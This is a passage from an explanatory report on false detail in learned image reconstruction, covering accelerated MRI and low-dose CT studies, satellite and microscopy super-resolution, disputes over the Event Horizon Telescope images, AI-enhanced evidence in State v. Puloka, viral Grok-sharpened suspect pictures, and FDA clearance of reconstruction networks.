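| Disagreement between networks | Sometimes | Not reliably | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Conformal interval | Covered on average | Covered on average, but can miss every lesion | Only if calibration cases include enough of it | Guarantee no longer holds |
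| Search of an image collection | No, it ignores the reconstruction | Shows the ambiguity if the collection has a match | Yes, if the collection includes it | Needs suitable images and the right forward model |
| Pasting a detail | Needs the residual check first | Tests the details that a user chooses | Yes, if the user has an example | Needs the right forward model |
| Conventional reconstruction of the same data | Often | No | Only if the scanner recorded it | Sometimes |
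| Repeat with the same sampling | Only errors that vary with the noise | No | No | No |
| Different sampling or a second sequence | Often | Often | Often | Often, if the error isn't shared |

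## Errors found in medical scans

The checks in the previous section can show that one image is doubtful, but not how often hospitals get misleading images. To measure that, researchers have to compare fast scans with better scans of the same patients.

The 2020 fastMRI challenge was an early public comparison of this kind. Research teams received raw multi-coil data from clinical scanners, with part of k-space missing to imitate a fast scan. The organisers kept the complete scans as reference images. Radiologists also ranked the entries. According to Iagaru and colleagues, even some of the highest-ranked entries contained hallucinations. A ranking depends on the overall impression an image makes, so an entry could do well despite a small false detail. The radiologists' rankings also often differed.

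The challenge's results show that a well-regarded network can hallucinate on real scan data. But the challenge tested research networks, and fastMRI's standard test problems use accelerations of four and eight, while most hospital products stay between two and four. The results therefore give little idea of how often products hallucinate in hospitals.

### What studies of commercial products measured

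In 2025, seven radiologists asked the makers of approved MRI tools for published studies of their products and collected 93, covering 12,177 patients. The tools came either from scanner manufacturers or from independent companies whose software works on finished images from any scanner.

| What the studies assessed | Scanner manufacturers' tools (82 studies) | Independent tools (11 studies) | All 93 |
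|---|---|---|---|
| Visual image quality | 94% | 91% | 94% |
| Signal or contrast relative to noise, in a large region | 94% | 64% | 90% |
| Small lesions, clearly | 22% | 82% | 29% |
| Small lesions, unclear whether assessed | 44% | 9% | 40% |

Neither of the two most common measurements is a good test for hallucinations. The signal-to-noise ratio of a large region rises when a network smooths the tissue, and it would hardly change if a small lesion disappeared at the same time. The seven radiologists give the example of an experimental super-resolution tool that made the border between grey and white matter much clearer. The tool also added a small lesion that didn't exist, enlarged one fluid-filled space around a blood vessel and removed a smaller one beside it. They chose this tool, which wasn't a commercial product, to show what can happen under extreme conditions.

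Most of the studies (83%) compared accelerated scans directly with unaccelerated ones, so they had the images needed for a better test. Many measured some form of diagnostic performance, which tests lesion detection indirectly. But only 27 of the 93 studies clearly looked for small, faint lesions, the ones a network is most likely to lose. The manufacturers supplied the studies, so unfavourable results may be missing.

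The seven radiologists conclude that hallucinations remain poorly investigated but are probably rare at two- to fourfold acceleration. (One of them holds stock or options in Subtle Medical, which makes one of the independent tools, and another runs the company AI Medical.) They reproduce a series of brain scans in which abnormalities mostly disappeared only above 24-fold acceleration, far beyond what the products use. This reasonably supports their conclusion for large lesions, but small ones can disappear at much lower acceleration.

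The lack of reported cases is also weaker evidence than the total of 12,177 patients might suggest. The average study had 131 patients. If researchers checked every image in a study of that size and found no hallucinations, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level, or about 230 patients a year in a hospital that scans 10,000. If they checked all 12,177 patients and found none, that limit would fall to about one in 4,000. Nobody has done this, because most of the studies didn't clearly look for small lesions.

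### Lesions that faded or disappeared

One of the studies that did look covered 33 patients with 94 brain metastases (tumours that have spread from elsewhere in the body). Readers missed five of the 94 on the accelerated images. The reported sensitivity, the share of real lesions that readers find, was 92%, but five misses would give 95%, so detections were probably counted differently for the two figures. Readers were more likely to miss tumours smaller than 4 mm that took up little contrast agent.

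The network may not have caused these misses. The scans used an unusual protocol that lowered the resolution in both directions, even though lowering it in one of them saves no time. Radiation oncologists outlining the tumours for treatment drew similar volumes on the fast and standard images. How much a miss matters depends on the patient. Missing a sixth tiny metastasis may change little, but missing the only one could leave a patient without treatment for cancer in the brain.

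The seven radiologists also published three cases involving commercial tools. In the first, a fivefold acceleration, slightly higher than the products usually use, cut a brain scan from 3 minutes 38 seconds to 45 seconds. Several small white-matter lesions became so faint that someone reading the scan could have missed them.

In the second case, a standard scan showed what were probably very small metastases. They were absent from a follow-up scan made with an AI tool and visible again on a later standard scan. The radiologists ruled out differences in slice position and head orientation as the cause. A doctor who trusted all three scans could have concluded that the tumours had responded to treatment and then returned.

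In the third case, a scan of the lower spine showed an uneven signal inside the spinal canal that looked as if it might be a tumour. A standard scan several days later was normal. The likely explanation is the faster acquisition, because shortening a sequence can change the signal from the moving fluid around the nerves. If so, the network may have accurately reconstructed a misleading measurement, and a better network wouldn't prevent the false finding.

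These cases show that commercial tools can be involved in clinically important errors, but not how often this happens, because nobody counted the scans they came from.

### New artefacts with Deep Resolve Boost

Much of the recent evidence concerns Deep Resolve Boost, which Siemens Healthineers builds into its scanners. Unusually, some details of its design are public. Ruff, Hauser and colleagues (2025), in *Multidisciplinary, Clinical Assessment of Accelerated Deep-Learning MRI Protocols*, describe it as an unrolled variational network. Siemens trained it on more than 25,000 fully sampled slices from volunteers. Volunteers probably have far fewer lesions than patients, so the learned prior may reflect little disease.

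Hakim, Rohner and colleagues compared the product's accelerated brain sequences with standard ones in *Deep Resolve Boost in 2D MRI for Neuroradiology*. Iagaru and colleagues quote their main results. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of the accelerated sequences, and at least as good as in the standard ones in 95.7%. However, 84.8% of the accelerated sequences had new artefacts, commonly in the brainstem and deep grey matter, and 27.3% had more pronounced artefacts. The hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum were also less clearly delineated.

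If these percentages refer to the same sequences, at least 79% had a new artefact and still counted as good or fair. This is direct evidence from clinical scans that a high quality rating doesn't rule out false structure.

Iagaru and colleagues introduce the results as evidence that hallucinations in MRI are not rare, but the 84.8% doesn't establish this because it counts artefacts of every kind. A faster scan can have more noise, stronger ghosts from skipped lines or different patient movement, all of which can produce artefacts without any false detail from the prior. The quoted figures don't separate these causes or give the number of artefacts that could have changed a diagnosis. The false temporal-lobe signals from this study, described in the previous section, show that some could have.

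A study could separate the causes by making three images of each patient: a standard scan, a conventional reconstruction of a fast scan, and the network's reconstruction of the same fast data. An artefact in both fast images probably comes from the acquisition, while one that appears only in the network's image comes from its processing. An independent panel could then judge whether an artefact from the network would change the radiology report. The comparison would also show whether a lesion missing from the network's image was visible in the conventional reconstruction.

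Kang (2025) used images of this kind to test a Philips product in ten healthy volunteers. The reference scan took 9 minutes 16 seconds and the fastest one 2 minutes 6 seconds. The network made the fast images look better, raising their median ratings from 3 out of 5 for every aspect of quality to between 4 and 4.5. The study can't show whether the network preserves lesions, because the volunteers were healthy.

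Other reports add less evidence than you might expect from their number. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* compared Siemens's Deep Resolve with conventional MRI in 113 pairs of sequences from 26 patients, using blinded quality ratings from four neuroradiologists. Hakim and colleagues' results show that such ratings can be favourable even when new artefacts are common. In *Insights into Accelerated MRI Protocols for Pediatric Brain Assessment in Emergency Cases*, Kendel, Bender and colleagues (2026) warn that readers could mistake a network's artefacts for lesions, but they base the warning on earlier research and didn't measure how often this happens.

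### Where learned reconstruction helped

A network can also make real lesions easier to find. Asari, Yasaka and colleagues tested this on 47 patients, 21 of whom had a total of 117 brain metastases (*Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, 2025). They reconstructed each 152-second scan twice, once with a network that mainly removes noise and once with a newer one that also increases resolution. Three readers marked suspected metastases without knowing which network had produced the image.

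The main result was a figure of merit, similar to the AUC, that combines the readers' confidence with the positions they marked. It averaged 0.842 for the super-resolution network and 0.797 for the older one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.088, so the data are compatible with almost no improvement.

| Metastases found | Older network | Super-resolution network |
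|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 95 of 117 | 92 of 117 |
| Reader 2 | 102 of 117 | 107 of 117 |
| Reader 3 | 76 of 117 | 81 of 117 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Together, the readers found 80% of the metastases with the newer network and 78% with the older one. They marked fewer false metastases with the newer network, but the reduction was significant only for the third reader, whose average fell from 0.47 to 0.23 per patient. The share of metastases found varied much more between readers than between networks, ranging from 69% to 92% with the newer network.

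This is encouraging evidence that super-resolution didn't fill the images with convincing false tumours. However, both images came from the same fast scan and went through a network, so we can't tell from the study whether either was better than a conventional image. Two other reviewers determined which lesions were real using other sequences, earlier and later scans and medical records. This is much more reliable than using the reconstruction alone, but it could still miss a tiny metastasis that never became visible elsewhere.

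Ruff and colleagues compared Deep Resolve Boost with conventional images in 33 patients who had just had surgery for a brain tumour. The network's protocol cut scan times by an average of 42% on a 1.5-tesla scanner and 29% on a 3-tesla one. A neuroradiologist, a neurosurgeon, a neuro-oncologist and a radiation oncologist strongly preferred the network's images. At 3 tesla, they saw similar amounts of remaining tumour in both sets of images, but at 1.5 tesla they found more with the network. The difference was largest in the neurosurgeon's readings, at four cases.

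More detected tumour could mean better detection or more false alarms. The study compared the readings with each other, not with later scans or tissue samples, so its results don't show which explanation is right. The two kinds of T1-weighted image at 1.5 tesla also came from different pulse sequences, which may explain part of the difference. Either way, the choice of protocol could affect whether a patient is offered more treatment.

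Faster scanning also prevents errors, because patients have less time to move. *Enhancing Hippocampal Subfield Visualization Through Deep Learning Reconstructed MRI Scans* (Clodi, Bender and colleagues, 2025) reports a small comparison of the same product for hippocampal imaging. Movement artefacts appeared in four of 36 people on the standard sequence and in one on the accelerated sequence. A restless patient who has the standard scan instead of the AI-accelerated one may therefore end up with a blurred image.

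### Faint liver lesions in low-dose CT

Hospitals use reconstruction networks in CT mainly to reduce radiation. Liver lesions are a demanding test because many differ only slightly from the surrounding tissue.

Photon statistics limit how far any method can go. Halving the tube current halves the number of photons and raises the relative noise in the readings by a factor of √2, even before electronic noise adds to it. For a known lesion on a known background, the ideal observer's d′ is therefore proportional to the square root of the dose. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, its AUC is

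AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

Suppose that at full dose a faint liver lesion has a d′ of 3 and a more obvious one has a d′ of 8. The calculated AUCs are:

| Dose | Faint lesion | Obvious lesion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.983 | above 0.999 |
| 50% | 0.933 | above 0.999 |
| 25% | 0.856 | 0.998 |
| 10% | 0.749 | 0.963 |

These are theoretical limits, not results from patients, and no reconstruction can exceed them.

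A claim that a product preserves lesion detection at a quarter of the dose could therefore hold for obvious lesions but not for faint ones. An average over both can hide the difference. If 90% of the lesions in a trial are obvious and 10% faint, cutting the dose to a quarter lowers the average AUC by only about 0.015, while the AUC for the faint lesions falls by 0.127. A useful trial would scan the same patients at both doses and report detection separately by lesion size and contrast.

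A radiologist who sees grain in a conventional low-dose image knows that a faint lesion could be hidden in it. Denoising also removes this warning, because a network can make a quarter-dose scan look as smooth as a full-dose one, although the measurements contain much less evidence about the lesion.

### Brain-volume software

Many hospitals use software to measure brain structures, since shrinkage can be a sign of disease. A network that slightly changes the contrast between tissues can move the boundaries the software draws, even if the image looks fine to a radiologist.

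In one study of patients with multiple sclerosis, AI-accelerated scans gave an average brain volume 0.9% lower than standard scans did, and a volume 4% higher for the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. For comparison, the brain typically shrinks by about 1% a year in healthy controls and 3% in people with Alzheimer's disease.

A bias of 0.9% is therefore almost as large as a year of normal shrinkage. Suppose a healthy person has a standard scan and then, a year later, an AI-accelerated one. The software would report a loss of about 1.9% instead of 1%. If the AI-accelerated scan came first, the reported loss would be only about 0.1%. Using the same protocol at both visits would remove most of this error, as long as no software update changed the network in between. But it wouldn't correct comparisons between a patient's AI-accelerated scans and a reference population that had standard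 scans.

Other studies found little or no bias. *Deep Learning Enables 60% Accelerated Volumetric Brain MRI While Preserving Quantitative Performance* (Bash, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested an independent tool in a prospective trial at several centres. The software that outlines brain structures gave broadly similar results.

Kang found no significant differences between the two scans in the volumes of six structures, including the hippocampus and the fluid-filled ventricles, among the ten volunteers and 22 patients. But the significance test for the patients treated each person's two scans as if they came from different people. If hippocampal volume varies by 10% from person to person, the average difference would have to be about 6% to reach significance in such a test with 22 patients, so the test could easily miss the biases seen in multiple sclerosis. Kang also plotted the differences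 within each person, which is more informative, and reported strong agreement.

Clodi and colleagues used a paired test for 36 people, 16 of whom had epilepsy. Overall hippocampal volumes didn't differ between standard and accelerated scans. Three measurements on the right side did differ significantly, but by no more than 0.15 standard deviations. (Clodi and colleagues report a 61% time saving, but their scan times of 3 minutes 51 seconds and 2 minutes 37 seconds give a saving of 32%.)

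Small average differences can still affect individual results. Clodi and colleagues compared the right and left hippocampus in each patient and counted abnormal differences among 19 subregions. In a patient with a scarred hippocampus, the software marked 13 subregions as abnormal on the standard scan and 15 on the accelerated one. In another patient, the counts were six and eight. Both scans correctly showed the overall abnormality, so the choice of scan is more likely to matter for a patient whose result depends on a single subregion.

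### Detection software and human readers

Most approved programs for finding or outlining lesions were built and tested on standard MRI scans, so smoother images with slightly different contrast are a distribution shift for them. Little published evidence shows how well these programs work after a hospital introduces AI acceleration.

Retraining can adapt a detection program to a new contrast or texture, but it can't recover a distinction that the reconstruction has lost. In the two-pixel example, suppose a program reports a lesion when the pixels differ by more than 3. It detects every lesion in accurate images, where the difference is 6, but none in the squared-error network's images, where the difference is 0.3. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would make it report a lesion in every patient with a reading of 5, including the 95% who are healthy, because their images are all identical. For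 the same reason, a detection program is a poor safeguard against reconstruction errors if it receives only the reconstructed image.

Human readers can adapt to a new appearance if they know what has changed. Kendel and colleagues say that images from a learned reconstruction can look unnatural to experienced radiologists because they have so little noise, and that the inside of a tumour may look more uniform than usual. They show conventional images of a 13-year-old with a complication of cancer beside images from a two-minute protocol. Small infarcts and bleeds could be hard to see on the accelerated fluid-suppressed images, so readers had to check other sequences carefully. Kendel and colleagues regard the fast protocols as a supplement for emergencies, and suggest that subtle malformations and surgical navigation may still need dedicated high-resolution scans.

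A radiologist can take such precautions only if they can tell how the image was processed, which may not be possible when the tools are built into the scanner. This matters most when the radiologist compares scans from different dates, as in the case of the disappearing metastases. A radiologist who knew that only the middle scan had gone through an AI tool would have good reason to repeat the standard sequence before concluding that the treatment had worked.

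Faster scanning may also leave radiologists less time to check a suspicious spot against neighbouring slices and other sequences. If a hospital uses it to examine more patients or take more images of each one, the same staff have more to read.

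## Satellite images, scientific images and enhanced photographs

A radiologist who doubts an accelerated scan can often ask for another sequence while the patient is still there. Outside medicine, a second measurement may be impossible, or much better than anything a hospital can get. Satellite maps, microscope images, pictures of black holes and police photographs also differ in who acts on them and in whether the original data survive.

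### Buildings from ten-metre pixels

Sentinel-2 images the land often and its data are free, but even its sharpest pixels are 10 metres wide, too coarse to show a house or a hedgerow. Super-resolution offers that detail without a commercial satellite. *From Sentinel-2 to 1-m Imagery* (2026) describes a benchmark for a tenfold increase in resolution. Each test image covers 1.6 × 1.6 kilometres, so a network has to turn 160 × 160 pixels into 1,600 × 1,600, producing a hundred values for every one measured in each colour band. If the satellite simply averaged each block of ground, 99% of the independent patterns in the fine image would lie in the null space, compared with 94% for a fourfold increase. The remaining 1% holds the broad shapes of fields, rivers and towns, so it still matters a lot.

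Both images in each of the new benchmark's pairs are real. In the Sentinel-2 test by Iagaru and colleagues, the coarse images were instead computed from the fine ones, which guarantees a perfect match but assumes that the satellite's blur is known. The new benchmark's references come from Jilin-1, a satellite constellation with 0.75-metre pixels. Its Sentinel-2 inputs are medians over many observations from 2022, which removes most clouds. But if a building burned down that October, most of the year's observations would still show it, and so would the median. A network that drew the building would be scored as wrong against a Jilin-1 image from December, even though it was faithful to its input. The benchmark's designers therefore treat the Jilin-1 images as references from another sensor, not as simultaneous ground truth. A yearly median is reasonable for mapping streets, but it won't show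 damage from last week's earthquake.

*Beyond Pretty Pictures* (Retnanto, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses repeated observations differently. Its network, SEN4x, combines several Sentinel-2 images with a prior learned from Pléiades Neo, a satellite with much finer pixels, to reach a resolution of 2.5 metres. Repeated passes add information when the pixel grid falls in a slightly different place each time. In the two-pixel example, suppose a second pass averages the second pixel with a neighbouring strip of ground known to have a value of 5. The flat object again gives 5, but (2,8) gives 6.5, so the second pass can tell them apart. This only works if the ground stays the same between passes.

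Retnanto and colleagues used the images to classify urban land cover in Hanoi, and the results were significantly better than with images from other super-resolution methods. This test is closer to the real use than PSNR is, but it can miss invented houses. If a network recognises the texture of a housing district and fills it with typical roofs, much of the area will get the right label even where individual houses are wrong.

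Scores for building maps have a similar weakness. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the mapped and real buildings overlap, divided by the area that either covers. *Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection* (2026) cites an earlier method that scored between 0.311 and 0.499 in four Chinese cities, with a mean of about 0.375. If the mapped and real buildings have the same total area, an IoU of 0.375 means that only 55% of the mapped area is really built on. But the IoU doesn't show how many of the mapped buildings are invented. If every house is 12 metres square and the map shows each one 3 metres too far north and 3 metres too far east, the IoU is 81/207, or 0.39. A map that places 39 houses in every hundred perfectly and misses the other 61 also scores 0.39, but only the first map would work well for estimating a town's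 population.

Damage assessment is difficult because, as Iagaru and colleagues found, changing the condition of some buildings barely changed the coarse image. A network trained mostly on ordinary scenes will tend to draw intact roofs, and after an earthquake that prior is out of date, like the one at the specialist clinic. A relief agency could then send its teams to the wrong district.

Satellite analysts have good ways to check a sharpened image. They can compare it with the Sentinel-2 original, which remains available, or send someone to visit the site. They can also compare it with images from satellites that have finer pixels. *DiffFuSR* (2025), which uses a diffusion model for super-resolution, lists several, including WorldView and PlanetScope. The checks are weaker for bands outside the visible colours, such as infrared, because Sentinel-2 records 13 bands and most high-resolution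 reference images contain only red, green and blue.

### Cells that the network has not seen

In fluorescence microscopy, dyes make chosen parts of a cell glow. More light gives a cleaner image, but it also fades the dye and can harm a living cell. Biologists therefore take dim, noisy images and may use a network to clean them up.

Learned reconstruction is risky in experiments because they often look for something unusual. Suppose a thin fibre in a cell gives an average of 5 photons per pixel, and a gap in the fibre gives 1. The camera counts a single photon at one point. With Poisson noise, the probability of this count is 3.4% if the fibre is intact there and 36.8% if it is broken, so a gap is about 11 times as likely to produce it. But if only one fibre pixel in a thousand was a gap in the training images, the probability of a gap is only 1.1%, and a network that learned from those images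 would draw a continuous fibre.

Suppose the biologist has added a drug that breaks these fibres, so that one pixel in ten is a gap. The same count then means a 55% probability of a gap. A network trained on untreated cells would fill in many of the gaps that the experiment was meant to measure. Conversely, a network trained on treated cells could add gaps to images of healthy ones.

*A Zero-Shot Deep Image Prior Framework for Denoising and Deconvolution* (2026) describes a method that fits a network only to the image being restored, much as ConvDecoder does for MRI. Because the network isn't trained on other images, it can't add fibres learned from another laboratory's cells. Its design still acts as a prior by making some patterns easier to produce than others. If the fitting runs for too long, the network will also reproduce the noise.

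The laboratory can often check the result. It can keep the raw frames, prepare another sample and use ten times as much light, which would raise the averages to 50 and 10 photons and make them hard to confuse. It can't always repeat the observation on the same living cell, but a claim about what a drug does to fibres should also hold in other cells. Readers of the paper depend on its methods section to learn which images went through a network and what the network was trained on. They also need the raw images to see whether a conventional method gives the same result.

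### The Event Horizon Telescope

In 2019 the Event Horizon Telescope (EHT), a worldwide network of radio telescopes, published the first image of a black hole, which shows a ring of light around a dark centre in the galaxy M87. Nobody can prepare a second black hole for comparison.

The telescope's forward model resembles that of MRI. Each pair of telescopes measures one spatial frequency of the sky at a time, and the Earth's rotation moves that frequency along a curve. Eight telescopes form only 28 pairs, so most of the frequency plane stays empty. The atmosphere and the electronics also add an unknown error θ to the phase at each telescope. Astronomers can remove these errors by adding the phases around a triangle of telescopes:

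(φ₁₂ + θ₁ − θ₂) + (φ₂₃ + θ₂ − θ₃) + (φ₃₁ + θ₃ − θ₁) = φ₁₂ + φ₂₃ + φ₃₁

The sum is called a closure phase. It depends only on the object, but taking sums loses some information, since 28 phases yield only 21 independent closure phases.

With so much left open, the collaboration took unusual care over the prior. Separate teams made images of M87 without seeing one another's results, so no team could steer towards a ring because another had found one. The collaboration also tuned its methods on synthetic sources, for which it knew the right answer. Neither step involved deep learning, but both would work just as well for testing a neural network.

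Isolation prevents copying, but it can't fill in frequencies that nobody measured. In *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole* (2022), a team led by Makoto Miyoshi made this its central objection, arguing that the gaps in the data, together with a narrow field of view, would produce a ring of about 40 microarcseconds whatever M87 looked like. The team's own image of the public data shows a core, several knots and a jet, but it also contains false structure. In *Independent Reanalysis of the M87 Galactic Center Radio Observational Data* (2022), Japan's national observatory, NAOJ, points out a bright spot at the edge that came from the imaging method.

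The EHT collaboration replied that its M87 images were "among the most vetted interferometric images ever published". It cited four independent analyses that had found the ring using various techniques, and said that Miyoshi's team had misunderstood the data and methods. Miyoshi's team answered in *Comments on "Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data"* (2022) that one of the four analyses had produced a ring when it started from a ring, and an image close to the team's own when it started from a single point. The plug-and-play method in the two-pixel example behaves the same way. If the result depends on the starting image, agreement between analysts who all start from a ring is weak evidence that the ring is real.

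Analysts can test the objection by simulating what the same telescopes would have recorded from a source that isn't a ring, then running the usual method on the simulated data. If rings keep appearing, the critics are right. The collaboration's synthetic tests are therefore better evidence than the number of teams that agreed, though Miyoshi's team still maintains that the ring is an artefact. Data from additional telescopes would be even better evidence, because they would shrink the null space.

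A second dispute concerns the black hole at the centre of our own galaxy. *An independent hybrid imaging of Sgr A* (2024), also by Miyoshi's group, presents an image stretched from east to west instead of the EHT's ring. The group considers its image more reliable because the residuals in signal strength were half as large as the ring's. But the residuals in the closure quantities, which errors at individual telescopes can't affect, were about the same size for both images, which greatly weakens the argument.

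According to heise online's *Allegedly faulty image of Sagittarius A*, the EHT replied mainly that Miyoshi's group had ignored how quickly this black hole changes. The collaboration's own *First Sagittarius A* Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* found that the signal varied by about 100% for some pairs of telescopes. A method that assumes a still object can turn changes over time into false shape while keeping the residual small, because the forward model is wrong. Miyoshi's group later chose from up to a billion candidate images by their closure-phase residuals, and the selected image does appear to have a dark centre.

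The collaboration has published the data, so outsiders could make these criticisms and others could test them. No one had to act on the image while they argued, whereas doctors and police usually have to act before such a dispute can be settled.

### Why a face from a few pixels is mostly prior

Suppose a security camera records a face 160 millimetres wide across 12 pixels, so that each pixel covers about 13 millimetres. A mole 4 millimetres across fills 7% of one pixel. If the mole is 50 grey levels darker than the skin (on a scale of 256), it darkens that pixel by only 3.5 levels. Noise and compression can easily hide a change that small.

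A program that enlarges this face to 192 × 192 pixels has to supply 256 values for each one the camera recorded. The 144 recorded values contain some information about the hair, the outline of the head and the shadows under the brow. The eyelids, the skin and the exact line of the mouth, which are the details we use to recognise someone, come almost entirely from other people's faces. Two strangers with similar colouring can give the same 144 values within the noise, and the program would then return the same sharp face for both.

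A mask removes even the 144 values, because the covered part of the face sends no light to the camera. Everything about that part lies in the null space, except what can be inferred from the shape of the cloth.

The invented face will also resemble real people. If one man in 10,000 looks so much like it that an acquaintance would be struck by the likeness, a country with 100 million men has 10,000 such men.

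### State v. Puloka

In 2024, a Washington State court had to decide whether a jury could see video made in this way. Joshua Puloka was accused of murdering three people outside a bar near Seattle in 2021. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of blurred video of the shooting on an iPhone, and the defence wanted to show an enhanced version. According to CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Puloka*, Puloka claimed that the video would show him trying to calm the situation and then firing in self-defence.

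The defence's expert, a filmmaker, had used Topaz Video AI, a commercial program. Resch's *When AI Invents the Pixels* describes the hearing in detail. The filmmaker said he didn't know what videos the program had learned from or whether it used generative AI. The prosecution's expert, a certified forensic video analyst, testified that the enhanced frames had about 16 times as many pixels as the originals, and that the program had added and removed information. He also said objects had changed shape and colour.

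He also objected that the enhanced version had lost information about how the video was compressed. A phone stores some video frames in full and builds the others from neighbouring frames plus recorded changes. An analyst can work out from the original file which frames were stored in full and judge how far to trust a detail.

Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video on 29 March. Washington follows the Frye rule, under which a new technique must be generally accepted in the relevant scientific community. McCullough decided that this community was forensic video analysts, not film-makers, and that they had neither reviewed nor accepted the program and could not reproduce its results. He also found that the video "does not show with integrity what actually happened", and that the risk of confusing the jury and of a trial within a trial about the software outweighed any value it had.

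The reasoning is sound, but the sixteenfold increase in pixels is the weakest part of the case against the video. Forensic analysts accept older methods of enlargement that also compute 15 of every 16 pixels. Nearest-neighbour enlargement repeats each recorded pixel, and bicubic enlargement takes a fixed weighted average of the pixels nearby. The important difference is that these values come only from the recording, by a formula that anyone can repeat. The result may still be wrong. For a reading of 5, nearest-neighbour enlargement gives (5,5) even when the object is (2,8). But the jury can see from a blocky picture how little the camera recorded, which a sharp picture would hide.

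Resch adds that AI programs can give different results for the same video on different runs. Courts treat this as a defect because forensic work must be reproducible. The variation could also be informative. If twenty runs gave a suspect twenty different mouths, a jury would see that the camera had not recorded the mouth. Similar results would prove much less, since they might all come from the same prior.

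Both sides used the original video at trial. The jury convicted Puloka in May 2024, and he received life without parole. The trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but Resch knew of no published American decision that had allowed generative enhancement as trial evidence.

### Sharpened suspects and unmasked officers

Outside court, people act on pictures that no judge has examined. After the activist Charlie Kirk was shot in Utah in September 2025, the FBI released grainy pictures of a man it wanted to identify. Users of X asked xAI's chatbot, Grok, to sharpen them. The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Utah then posted one of the results on Facebook as a "much clearer image of the suspect".

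DW's *AI image of Kirk shooter fuels conspiracy* (2025) compared the AI picture with the original. In the AI picture, the man had smooth, waxy skin and a watch that the original didn't show, and an extra person stood behind him. When the police published a mugshot of the man they had arrested, people noticed that his ears and mouth differed from those in the AI picture and claimed that the FBI had the wrong man. So a false face can make people doubt a correct identification as well as suggest an incorrect one. PolitiFact reported that the picture still carried a Grok watermark when the sheriff's office posted it. The office only later added that AI had apparently enhanced the picture.

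In January 2026, a masked Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, and users asked Grok to remove his mask. Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics at Berkeley, told NPR that AI enhancement "has a tendency to hallucinate facial details" (*AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*, 2026). The false face Grok generated spread with the name Steve Grove, though it is unclear where the name came from. At least two men with that name, neither connected to the shooting, became targets of public anger. One owns a gun shop in Missouri and happens to resemble the false face. He told Tuquero that he had never been to Minnesota (*Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, 2026). Meta removed his personal Facebook account and rejected his appeal.

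Later that month, people shared an enhanced still from a video of the shooting of Alex Pretti, also in Minneapolis. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) notes that an agent had no head and that a leg merged into a gun on the ground. Some viewers still thought the picture showed a gun in Pretti's hand, so these obvious errors evidently didn't stop them from trusting the rest of the image. Lead Stories' *Flawed AI Enhanced Image of ICE Encounter with Alex Pretti* (2026) went through the original videos frame by frame and found that another agent had already disarmed him by the moment shown.

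These reports cover pictures that went wrong in public, so they can't show how often police or the public misuse enhancement. They do show that some police forces lacked basic rules. Police in League City, Texas, released a blurry mugshot that they had sharpened with a design program, and told reporters they had no formal policy on AI, according to Police1's *Texas police review AI use after edited mugshot draws scrutiny*. In September 2026, a sheriff in North Carolina withdrew an AI-altered picture of people linked to a break-in. Public Radio East's *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that his office will now use only unaltered images to identify suspects.

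### How the uses compare

| Use | Who acts on the image | Original data | Check against the world | Separate reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite mapping | Planners, relief agencies | Public archive | A site visit or a sharper satellite | Easy, since anyone can use the archive |
| Microscopy | Researchers and their readers | Depends on the laboratory | New samples, more light | Possible if the raw images are public |
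| Event Horizon Telescope | Astronomers | Public | Only further observations | Part of the original procedure |
| Video in *Puloka* | A jury | Preserved and shown in court | Witnesses and other evidence | Experts on both sides had the original |
| Pictures on social media | Police and the public | Often survives, but separated from the copy | Usually only once someone identifies the person | None before the picture spreads |

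Of these images, the one of the black hole in M87 is the hardest to check and was made with the most care. Nobody could visit M87, so astronomers had independent teams reconstruct the image and tested their methods on simulated sources. An enhanced photograph that shows the wrong face is much easier to disprove once the police have found the right person, but by then strangers may already have acted on it.

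Preserved data also help only if the people looking at the image see them. The FBI had published its original pictures before the arrest in Utah, but many people still compared the mugshot with the sharpened copy. A police force that wants help from the public could publish only the original frame, or enlarge it with a method that leaves the blocks visible.

The League City police had already arrested the woman in the blurry mugshot, so they may have been able to photograph her again. The department now plans to make sure booking photographs are clear when officers take them.

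## What regulators ask of reconstruction software

A regulator must authorise medical reconstruction software before a hospital can buy it, whereas in *Puloka* a judge examined the enhancement software only after the defence had used it.

In the United States that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the usual route is the 510(k), named after a section of the law on medical devices. The maker must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate, rather than prove from scratch that it is safe and effective. Both products must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety, and the maker's data must show that the new product is as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA then "clears" the product. Approval is a separate, more demanding process, mostly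 for the riskiest devices. Scanners and their reconstruction software usually belong to Class II, the middle of three classes.

A comparison with a predicate can miss any error that the two products share. If the predicate and the new network both return the flat image (5,5) for every reading of 5, their images match for every patient and omit every lesion. Testers could detect the error only if they also knew what was in the patient.

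### Two cleared reconstruction networks

The FDA cleared GE's Deep Learning Image Reconstruction for CT in April 2019. The predicate was ASiR-V, GE's own iterative method. GE wrote the public summary, which Innolitics reproduces in full on its website.

GE ran both methods on identical raw data, so the dose was the same and only the reconstruction differed. Most tests used phantoms, manufactured test objects of known composition. GE measured noise, sharpness, streaks and the accuracy of the CT numbers, and used a mathematical observer to test the detection of faint objects. Nine radiologists then reviewed 60 past cases reconstructed both ways, with three reading each case. They rated quality for diagnosis on a five-point scale and compared the sharpness and noise texture of the two versions side by side. Finally, a radiologist looked at faint and small lesions in the abdomen and pelvis and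 confirmed that the images were good enough for diagnosis.

Testers know what a phantom contains, but it has no vessels or organs that a network could fill in incorrectly. The patient images do contain anatomy, but GE reports no independent diagnosis to check the readings against, and no count of lesions missed or invented with either method.

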